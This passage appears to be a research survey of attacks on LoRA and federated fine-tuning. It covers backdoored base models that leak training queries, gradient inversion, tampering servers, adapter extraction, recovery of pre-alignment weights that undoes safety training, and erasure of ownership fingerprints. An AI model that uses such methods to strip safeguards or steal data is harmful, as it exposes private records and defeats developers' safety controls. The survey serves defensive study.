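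Using LoRA for the company's fine-tuning gave little or no protection. The researchers measured how much of a real query the model reproduced from its beginning, taking the best of ten attempts. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the average fell from 81.5% to 72.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B. Longer training made the leak worse because the model memorised the queries better.

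A much simpler defence is to leave the queries out of the training loss. The standard fine-tuning loss counts only the tokens of the answer, but some training software also counts those of the query, as the library used in this study did by default. Excluding the queries reduced the best-of-ten figure for Qwen2.5-7B from 63.5% to 14.3%, below the 27.4% for a model without a backdoor. The paper's abstract calls none of the tested defences satisfactory, but this one, reported in an appendix, looks effective against this attack. It would not protect sensitive text in the answers, which the model still has to learn.

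### How an update carries its inputs

In federated fine-tuning, an attacker who sees a client's update can try to reconstruct the text it was trained on. This attack, called gradient inversion, works because gradients are computed from the inputs.

Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FedSpy-LLM*, start from a single linear layer. If the rows of $Z$ are the vectors that represent the input tokens and the layer computes $Y = ZW$, then

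$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors. For example, if the input is a single token with the vector (2, 1, 0), and the loss has slopes of 0.5 and −1 with respect to the layer's two outputs, the gradient's columns are (1, 0.5, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). Both are multiples of the token's vector, so the attacker looks for the word in the vocabulary whose vector lies along the same line.

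With more tokens, each column mixes several vectors, but an attacker can still identify them if the layer is wide. For example, the vectors of 100 tokens span at most 100 dimensions of a layer with 4,096. The vector of a word that wasn't in the text will almost never lie within that small space, so the attacker can test each word in the vocabulary. The test stops working once the number of tokens reaches the width of the layer, because the columns can then span the whole space and every word passes.

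LoRA makes this limit much stricter. For the thin matrix $A$, the gradient has only as many columns as the adapter's rank. If the training text has 100 tokens and the rank is 16, the attacker gets only 16 mixtures of the 100 token vectors, and the vectors themselves generally no longer lie in the space those mixtures span. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) reports that DAGER, a strong earlier attack based on this test, works only if the number of tokens is no larger than the rank, which at rank 16 limits it to about one sentence.

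### What attackers recover from adapter updates

In 2025, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* still described a lack of research on leaks from PEFT updates. Newer attacks get around the rank limit by using other information.

Meerza and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but keeps each client's update and studies it. Their attack adjusts made-up inputs until they produce a gradient similar to the client's, then tries different word orders. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how well the recovered words matched the originals (100 is perfect), for batches of four short English sentences. SLoRA is a version of LoRA for federated training, and FedAdapter inserts small trainable layers into the frozen model.

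| Model | Full fine-tuning | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Training fewer parameters reduced the leakage, but the attacker still recovered roughly half the words. Recovery of word order fell further, and Llama-2's score for pairs of neighbouring words dropped from 93.1 to 36.3 with SLoRA and 30.0 with FedAdapter. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LoRA, where gradients usually revealed which important tokens appeared but not their exact order. The tokens alone may be enough for an attacker if they include a name and a diagnosis.

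Larger batches and longer texts also make the attack harder. With full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, the word score fell from 99.3 for a batch of one sentence to 51.7 for a batch of 64. With BERT and batches of four, it was about 92 for the short sentences but 66 for clinical notes. Reconstruction is also slow, taking 14 hours for the clinical notes on Llama-2-7B.

Images leak in a similar way. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes the reduced information in low-rank updates as one of two main obstacles to reconstructing images. Its attack compensates for the missing information with a generator trained on similar images.

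A server that breaks the protocol can do much more. In the attack by Sami and colleagues, the server gives clients a tampered base model and tampered LoRA matrices, so that the gradients contain the input tokens almost directly. They tested it mainly on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with rank-4 adapters and 16-token texts. Across five datasets, the server recovered 98–100% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, 86–91% from batches of 16, 60–66% from batches of 32 and 42–52% from batches of 64.

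A low rank gave little protection here. It limited how much the attacker could read from one layer, but an attacker who combined several layers did as well at rank 2 as with a single layer at rank 16. Training fewer parameters therefore hardly helps against a server that tampers, though it does help against one that only watches.

Tampering makes the model useless for its real task, which is a drawback for the attacker. But Sami and colleagues argue that clients often train in the background without watching the results, and that one round is enough to steal the data. The attack needs both the base model and the adapter to be altered, so clients could block this version by getting the base model from a trusted source.

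Clients can also choose which parameters to train. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes freezing the attention parameters to block some of the leaks that gradient inversion exploits, and argues that this barely affects fine-tuning quality. Clients would still train the feed-forward matrices, which were the most revealing in the membership tests on Llama-2. A federation that publishes its finished model might therefore make gradient inversion harder but membership inference easier.

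### Differential privacy and removing duplicates

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a very small number. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the stronger the guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000 times, which promises very little on paper.

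The usual method changes each training step. It shortens every example's gradient $g_i$ to at most a length $C$, adds random noise to the sum, and divides by the batch size $n$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same. This keeps an unusual record from dominating the step, and the noise hides its remaining influence.

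The method stopped both attacks on finished models, but it had serious drawbacks. Ran and colleagues tested values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 10 on Llama-2, and the best AUC never exceeded 0.54. However, the average loss on new medical questions rose from 0.95 to 1.09 at the weakest setting and 1.47 at the strictest. (The paper calls this figure perplexity, but its formula gives the average loss.) Training took 7 to 31 times as long.

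Zhang and colleagues studied backdoored base models using Llama-3.1-8B and maths problems. Without the defence, the best of ten attempts reproduced 83% of a query on average, compared with about 4% or less with it, even at $\varepsilon = 100$. However, the defence also reduced accuracy on the maths test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, so the low leakage may mainly reflect how little the model learned. Training with the defence took only about 1.5 times as much time and memory in this study, so the software may partly explain the much longer training times on Llama-2.

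Weaker versions of the defence preserve more accuracy but give less protection. Meerza and colleagues attacked BERT using film reviews in batches of four. Their word-recovery score was 77.2 with no defence, 71.5 with slight noise, 62.9 with clipping and 59.1 with both. They avoided stronger settings because accuracy fell substantially, but noise this slight gives no meaningful formal privacy guarantee.

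Clipping also stopped the tampering server in *MineGrad*, but noise did not. Clipping may fail against an attacker who adapts, because it shortens a gradient without changing its direction. The same attack still worked on updates from Adam, a common optimiser that rescales gradients, because the researchers compared only directions.

Removing duplicates is easier. If a record appears ten times, one pass through the data trains the model on it ten times. More passes made membership inference and query extraction easier, and duplicates probably have the same effect. Duplicates also weaken differential privacy, whose guarantee covers one record at a time. If the data contains ten copies of a letter, the limit on their combined influence is roughly ten times the original $\varepsilon$.

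Finding exact copies takes little computing time, but near-copies, such as a series of letters about one patient, need more careful matching. In federated training, nobody sees all the data, so copies held by different clients are hard to find. Removing duplicates also does not protect a sensitive record that appears only once.

### Secure aggregation hides what safety checks need

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 3, 5 and 4. The first and second share the secret 20, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 50. They send:

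- first hospital: 3 + 20 + 7 = 30
- second hospital: 5 − 20 + 50 = 35
- third hospital: 4 − 7 − 50 = −53

The messages look random, but they add up to 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4. The server gets the correct total, so model quality doesn't drop. The method does require extra communication and a way to handle clients that drop out, whose secrets would otherwise stay in the sum.

This would stop the attack in *FedSpy-LLM*, which needs individual updates, but not an attack by a dishonest server that sends different parameters to different clients. Sami and colleagues sent parameters that made every client except the targets return a zero gradient on the relevant matrices, so the sum contained only the targets' data. They recovered every token of 16-token texts and about 80% of 32-token texts, with the same result for 25 clients as for 100. Clients could make this harder by checking with one another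 that they all received the same parameters.

The sum of the clients' gradients can also leak training data by itself. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a curious client that only takes part in training. From two successive versions of the shared model, the client works out the average gradient and removes its own contribution. It then identifies some of the other clients' sentences, subtracts their gradients, and searches the remainder for more. In the best case, this recovered 80.2% of the sentences exactly, and every sentence it reported was real. The batches held up to four times as many tokens as the layer width, a size at which earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences.

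Secure aggregation can't prevent this, because every client is supposed to receive the new model. But the attack assumes full fine-tuning and a single gradient from each client per round. It also uses the gradients of the layers that convert between words and vectors, which LoRA normally leaves frozen. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that summed updates can leak data in general than that adapters are at risk.

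More seriously, secure aggregation stops the checks that protect refusals from working, because robust aggregation rules and Safe-FedLLM's classifier both need individual updates. In the example above, the server would see only 12 and could not tell whether the 5 came from an attacker. It could still realign the combined model, but it wouldn't know which client to exclude.

One compromise is to aggregate updates in small groups. If 15 hospitals form five groups of three, the server can inspect five sums and discard a suspicious one. But each hospital's update is mixed with only two others instead of 14, and discarding a group with one attacker also discards the updates from two honest hospitals.

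A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update satisfies a rule without revealing the update. Simple rules, such as a maximum length, are the easiest to prove. A length limit would stop a client from overwhelming the average, but it would do little against attackers who send updates of ordinary size. A proof that the update passes a linear classifier like Safe-FedLLM's would be more useful, but it would take more computing time and would work only if clients couldn't train their updates to pass the classifier.

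## How adapters and fine-tuned models can be stolen

If a company builds a medical chatbot from a public base model and sells access to it, rivals can download the same base, so only the adaptation is secret. A rival who copies the adapter file can combine it with the base to reconstruct the full model. A rival who can only send questions to the chatbot can ask the base the same questions and compare the answers to see what the adaptation changed, which would be impossible if the base were secret too.

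Such a rival could learn the adapter's structure, meaning the tuning method, the layers it changes and its rank. They could recognise the same adapter in another service, as an owner looking for stolen copies also wants to do. They could imitate its behaviour by training a copy on its answers, or they could recover actual weights. Being able to do one of these doesn't imply being able to do the others.

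### Why the exact LoRA matrices stay hidden

LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding $AB^{\top}$, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

$$(AR)(BR^{-\top})^{\top} = A\,R\,R^{-1}B^{\top} = AB^{\top}$$

where $R^{-\top}$ is the transpose of $R$'s inverse. At rank 1, $R$ is a single number. If $A = (2, 4)$ and $B = (3, 1)$, doubling $A$ to $(4, 8)$ and halving $B$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$ leaves the product unchanged. The model behaves identically with either pair, so no number of questions can show which one the owner has.

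This protects the owner very little, because any pair of matrices with the same product works equally well. The product itself is hard to determine from the model's answers alone, since two different adapters may produce the same answers to every question the attacker tries. But if the owner publishes the merged weights and the base model is public, anyone can subtract the base weights from the merged weights and factor the difference into a working adapter.

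### What a comparison with the base reveals

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, measured how much a service's outputs reveal about its adapter. Their method, VectorHijack-SR, sends each input $x$ to both the service and a local copy of the base, and subtracts the outputs:

$$r(x) = O_{\text{service}}(x) - O_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The outputs here are the scores a model gives to each possible answer. If the base model scores three labels at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and the service scores them at 3.0, 0.4 and 0.5, subtracting the base model's scores from the service's gives (1.0, −0.6, 0). The researchers summarised the size and pattern of these differences over many inputs. They then trained a classifier on services whose adapters they knew and tested it on other services.

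Most of the tests used small language models that classify text. On MNLI, the models classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on AG News they classify news stories by topic. Random guessing would identify the tuning method 25% of the time and the range of the LoRA rank (low, medium or high) 33% of the time.

| Model and task | Tuning method identified | Rank range identified |
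|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 8 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 21 of 24 | 7 of 12 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 12 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 15 of 18 | 8 of 9 |

The method results were clearly better than guessing in all four cases, but the rank results were in only two. The classifier also chose from a fixed list of structures. When Yao and colleagues added a check for structures outside the list, the check missed ones closely related to LoRA.

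Chatbots are harder to analyse. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote freely, the classifier identified the right method half the time and did no better than chance on rank. When answers were restricted to a single token, it got every method and every rank range right. Once the service and the base model have written different words, their later scores are based on different texts, which obscures the adapter's effect.

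All of this assumes that the attacker runs exactly the same base model as the service. Small changes to the base model did little harm to the results on BERT, but the test for detecting a mismatch had close to chance accuracy, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the comparison was valid.

### Recognising an adapter in another service

In a stricter test, Yao and colleagues trained several BERT adapters separately but with the same task, tuned layers and rank. The classifier had to decide whether two sets of outputs came from the same adapter. On five services it hadn't seen, it reached an AUC of 0.940 (95% confidence interval 0.889 to 1.000).

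An owner could use this method to look for stolen copies, but not to prove theft. At the setting that caught 95% of true matches, it also matched 10% of pairs that came from different adapters. At that rate, an owner who checked 1,000 services that hadn't copied the adapter would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Five services are also too few to show how well the method would work across the internet.

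*Origin Tracer* (2025) addresses the related problem of finding which base model a LoRA-tuned model came from, even if someone has disguised the weights by rotating them. It identified fine-tuning in all 31 open models it tested. But it needs the inputs and outputs of every layer, which a hosted service doesn't provide.

### Imitating an adapter through queries

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that copy a model's behaviour from attacks that extract its training data or hidden prompts.

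Yao and colleagues found that working out an adapter's structure first, so that the copy could have the same one, did not reduce the number of queries needed to copy it on MNLI. To agree with the original on 80% of inputs, an attacker who first worked out the structure needed 200 queries, while one who simply trained a copy on the original's answers needed 100. The result was the same in all three runs.

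They also compared ways to produce a copy in adapter form. Training an adapter with the inferred structure gave an accuracy of 0.356, hardly better than guessing among three labels. Training an ordinary copy and then converting it into an adapter gave 0.517 but took about 4.5 times as much training. Both copies are poor, but copies in the earlier comparison agreed with the original on about 80% of inputs, so the low scores may reflect the settings of this test more than any limit on imitation.

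Image classifiers provide better evidence that extraction can work. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, assumed that the attacker knew only what the classifier was for and the names of its categories. A language model wrote descriptions of objects in each category, an image generator turned them into pictures, and the attacker trained a LoRA copy with the help of 10,000 queries to the original. The researchers report the copy's accuracy as a share of the original's:

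| Image set | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUBS200) | 83.1% | 56.9% |
| General objects (Caltech256) | 94.5% | 68.8% |
| Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | 96.6% | 76.1% |
| Food (Food101) | 88.5% | 48.9% |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 88.7% | 62.0% |

The best result with a different base model was 76.1%, although the abstract gives the 96.6% figure as if it also held in that case. Knowing the base seems to matter more than the choice of attack. An older method that queried the classifier with existing photographs reached 77% to 93% with the same base, but only 8% to 49% with a different one. Some of each copy's accuracy must also come from the public base model and the category names, which are not secret either.

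In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) train a copy of a language model by using the original's responses to decide which of the copy's own answers to favour. This resembles how developers align language models with preferences. The researchers conclude from a theoretical analysis that the method needs fewer queries than ordinary imitation and weakens watermarks in the original's text.

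An adapter can leak even before its owner offers it as a service. Suppose a provider trains an adapter on a customer's private records, using encryption so that neither side sees the other's asset. Existing systems of this kind show the customer some intermediate results. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, tested whether a customer could use these to copy the adapter. The customer fits parameters $\hat\theta$ so that their own model reproduces the values $o_t$ that the system showed for inputs $X_t$:

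$$\min_{\hat\theta}\ \sum_t \big\| g(X_t;\hat\theta) - o_t \big\|^2$$

where $g$ computes the same kind of value. With RoBERTa-large on a sentiment task, the internal representations from one training step on 32 examples were enough. The copy agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. The final scores alone gave about 94%, once the customer had added public sentences as extra queries.

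In the three easier tasks, a model that the customer trained alone on their own data already agreed with the provider's on up to 92.2% of inputs, so the 94% is less impressive than it seems. The gain was clearer on RTE, a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another. There, the better of the two attacks on each system reached 83% to 93% agreement, compared with at most 72% for the customer's own model.

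### Recovering the weights from before fine-tuning

A developer may publish only the aligned versions of a model and keep the unaligned base weights private. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover those weights from several published versions if the alignment used LoRA.

Let $W'_i = W + M_i$ be the merged matrix in version $i$, where $W$ is the secret original and $M_i$ is the LoRA change, with rank at most $k$. A single version doesn't determine $W$, because many splits into $W$ and $M_i$ are possible. With several versions, an attacker can look for one shared matrix that differs from all of them only by low-rank changes:

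$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| W'_i - (W + M_i) \big\|^2 \qquad \text{with } \text{rank}(M_i) \le k$$

To see why this works, suppose three fine-tuned versions of a model each differ from the original in a different row of one matrix, which is a rank-1 change. At least two versions still agree on every row, so a majority vote recovers the original. With only two versions, the attacker would see which rows differ but not which version had changed them. Real LoRA changes affect whole matrices, so the method needs repeated estimation instead of a vote, but it also relies on what the versions have in common.

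The attack needs no training data and doesn't require running the model. Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from five fine-tuned versions that users had posted on a sharing site. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used 12 versions after instruction training and eight after alignment with DPO. In the DPO case, the recovered weights typically had a squared error of about $10^{-22}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for the aligned versions themselves. The recovery took under five minutes with enough consumer graphics cards running in parallel.

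An attacker can therefore undo safety training that a developer adds separately to each version with LoRA, even if the developer never publishes the original model. But if the developer aligns the model once and then makes all the versions from the aligned model, the attack recovers the aligned weights, because those are what the versions share. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family whose developers had aligned several versions with LoRA. They also knew of no defence, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

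Harmful fine-tuning can already remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, so the attack adds little to that danger. It would matter more if the developer had also used LoRA to suppress dangerous knowledge, because the attacker would recover a model with that knowledge intact and wouldn't need any data to reteach it.

### Limiting what a service shows

A service can make its outputs less detailed. Yao and colleagues tested how well VectorHijack-SR identified an adapter's structure under different limits:

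| What the service shows | Tuning method identified | Rank range identified |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 42% | 78% |
| Scores rounded to two decimals | 42% | 78% |
| Highest scores only | 50% | 67% |
| Highest scores, coarsely rounded | 25% | 44% |
| Label only | 25% | 33% |

Ordinary rounding had no effect, while showing only the label reduced both results to the level of guessing. The method was already less accurate here than in the main BERT test, so the fall from 42% to 25% is only two cases in 12. The paper is also inconsistent about how much usefulness is lost by showing only labels, with no loss in one table and a loss of 0.167 in another. Replacing $A$ and $B$ with another pair that has the same product gave no protection, as expected from the algebra.

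Returning less detailed outputs does more to hide a model's structure than to prevent imitation, because an attacker can still train a copy on the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest deploying several different LoRA adapters but describe this defence as preliminary.

For joint training, Xie and colleagues propose keeping every value that depends on the adapter encrypted until training ends. In their tests, accuracy stayed within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training. This prevents the leak during training, but customers can still query the finished service.

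### Watermarks for adapters

Watermarks don't prevent theft, but they can help an owner prove it. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, hide a secret matrix $C$ between the two LoRA matrices during training, so that the model learns with

$$W' = W + A\,C\,B^{\top}$$

The owner then splits $C$ into $C_1C_2$ and publishes $AC_1$ and $BC_2^{\top}$, which look like an ordinary adapter. For example, at rank 1 with $C = 6$, the owner could publish $2A$ and $3B$. The same product can be factored in many ways, which keeps the exact factors hidden from an attacker and, in this case, also hides the owner's mark.

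The same freedom lets a thief invent a different $C$ and claim the adapter. The owner therefore trains with two secret matrices in turn and must show that the adapter works about equally well with either. According to Oh and colleagues, a forger can't produce a working second matrix without retraining. The watermark didn't reduce performance. Llama-2-7B averaged 82.7% on commonsense questions with SEAL and 81.7% with ordinary LoRA.

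An owner needs access to the suspected weights to check for this watermark. The ownership check also requires the owner's matrices to reproduce the suspected adapter exactly, so a thief might evade it by tuning the adapter a little further, unless the verifier allows some tolerance.

*LoRAGuard* (2025) instead uses a watermark that the owner can check by querying the model. The owner trains the adapter to give a fixed answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger, which is a harmless backdoor. Users can subtract an adapter from a model as well as add it, so the owner plants a second trigger that works after subtraction. The owner also combines the adapter with unrelated ones during training so that the watermark survives merging.

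On the language model Flan-T5-large, both triggers still worked every time after the adapter was merged with three others. After a merge with nine others, the triggers worked 100% and 68% of the time, but accuracy on the adapter's real task had fallen to 59%, which would make the stolen adapter much less useful to the thief. When the smallest 90% of the adapter's weights were set to zero, one trigger worked nearly 100% of the time and the other more than 80%. The watermark also survived fine-tuning on 1,500 examples from the same task.

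### Whether further fine-tuning erases the mark

Researchers have studied fingerprints for whole models in more detail. A fingerprint is usually a secret prompt with a fixed reply. The loss in further fine-tuning has no term to preserve that reply, just as it usually has none to preserve refusals, so the fingerprint survives only if the training happens not to change it.

*DNF* (2026) compares fingerprints after two more rounds of LoRA training, each on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions or conversation. *KinGuard* (2026) uses two passes through larger instruction sets. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) instead tests text watermarks, which are statistical patterns in everything the model writes. The table shows how often the secret prompt still worked for fingerprints and, for watermarks, the share of watermarked texts that a detector caught when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

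| Tested in | Mark | Detected after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *DNF* | IF (fingerprint) | 100% |
| *DNF* | HashChain (fingerprint) | 0% |
| *KinGuard* | Chain & Hash (fingerprint) | 0% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | WoE (text watermark) | 60–66% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | GaussMark (text watermark) | 37–39% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | KGW-D (text watermark) | 17–19% |

The choice of secret prompt probably explains much of the gap between the fingerprints. IF uses tokens that are rare in ordinary training text, whereas HashChain, which appears to be the same method as Chain & Hash, uses natural-sounding prompts. Rare tokens are also easier for a thief to notice and block.

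*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* disputes these results, reporting that Chain & Hash resists fine-tuning and also works for LoRA adapters. Both tests that found the fingerprint erased come from papers proposing a rival one, whose developers had less reason to find the best settings for Chain & Hash. An owner who relies on any fingerprint should test it against the kind of fine-tuning a thief would plausibly do.

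Merging a stolen model with another model can erase fingerprints that survive fine-tuning. In *MEraser* (2025), IF and another fingerprint survived ordinary fine-tuning, but merging reduced detection of both to 0%. *KinGuard* also reports that IF quickly disappeared in merges, although *DNF* found it fairly robust to merging. *KinGuard*'s own method teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of a single reply, and its detection rate stayed near 100% in every merge tested.

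Other designs have different weaknesses. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a model forget chosen facts and uses the gaps as the fingerprint. The fingerprint resists merging, but the facts gradually return with more fine-tuning. *EverTracer* (2025) has the model memorise certain texts, then tests ownership by checking for them with membership inference, a privacy attack. It also reports good resistance to merging. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) puts the fingerprint in an adapter that an owner can add to later versions of a model. On Mistral, these transferred fingerprints lost some of their resistance to further training.

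A secret prompt is unlikely to help against a thief who trains a copy on answers to ordinary questions, because the training data doesn't include the prompt or its reply. A text watermark is more likely to pass into the copy because it is present in every answer. The extraction method of Liang and colleagues aims to weaken this watermark protection.
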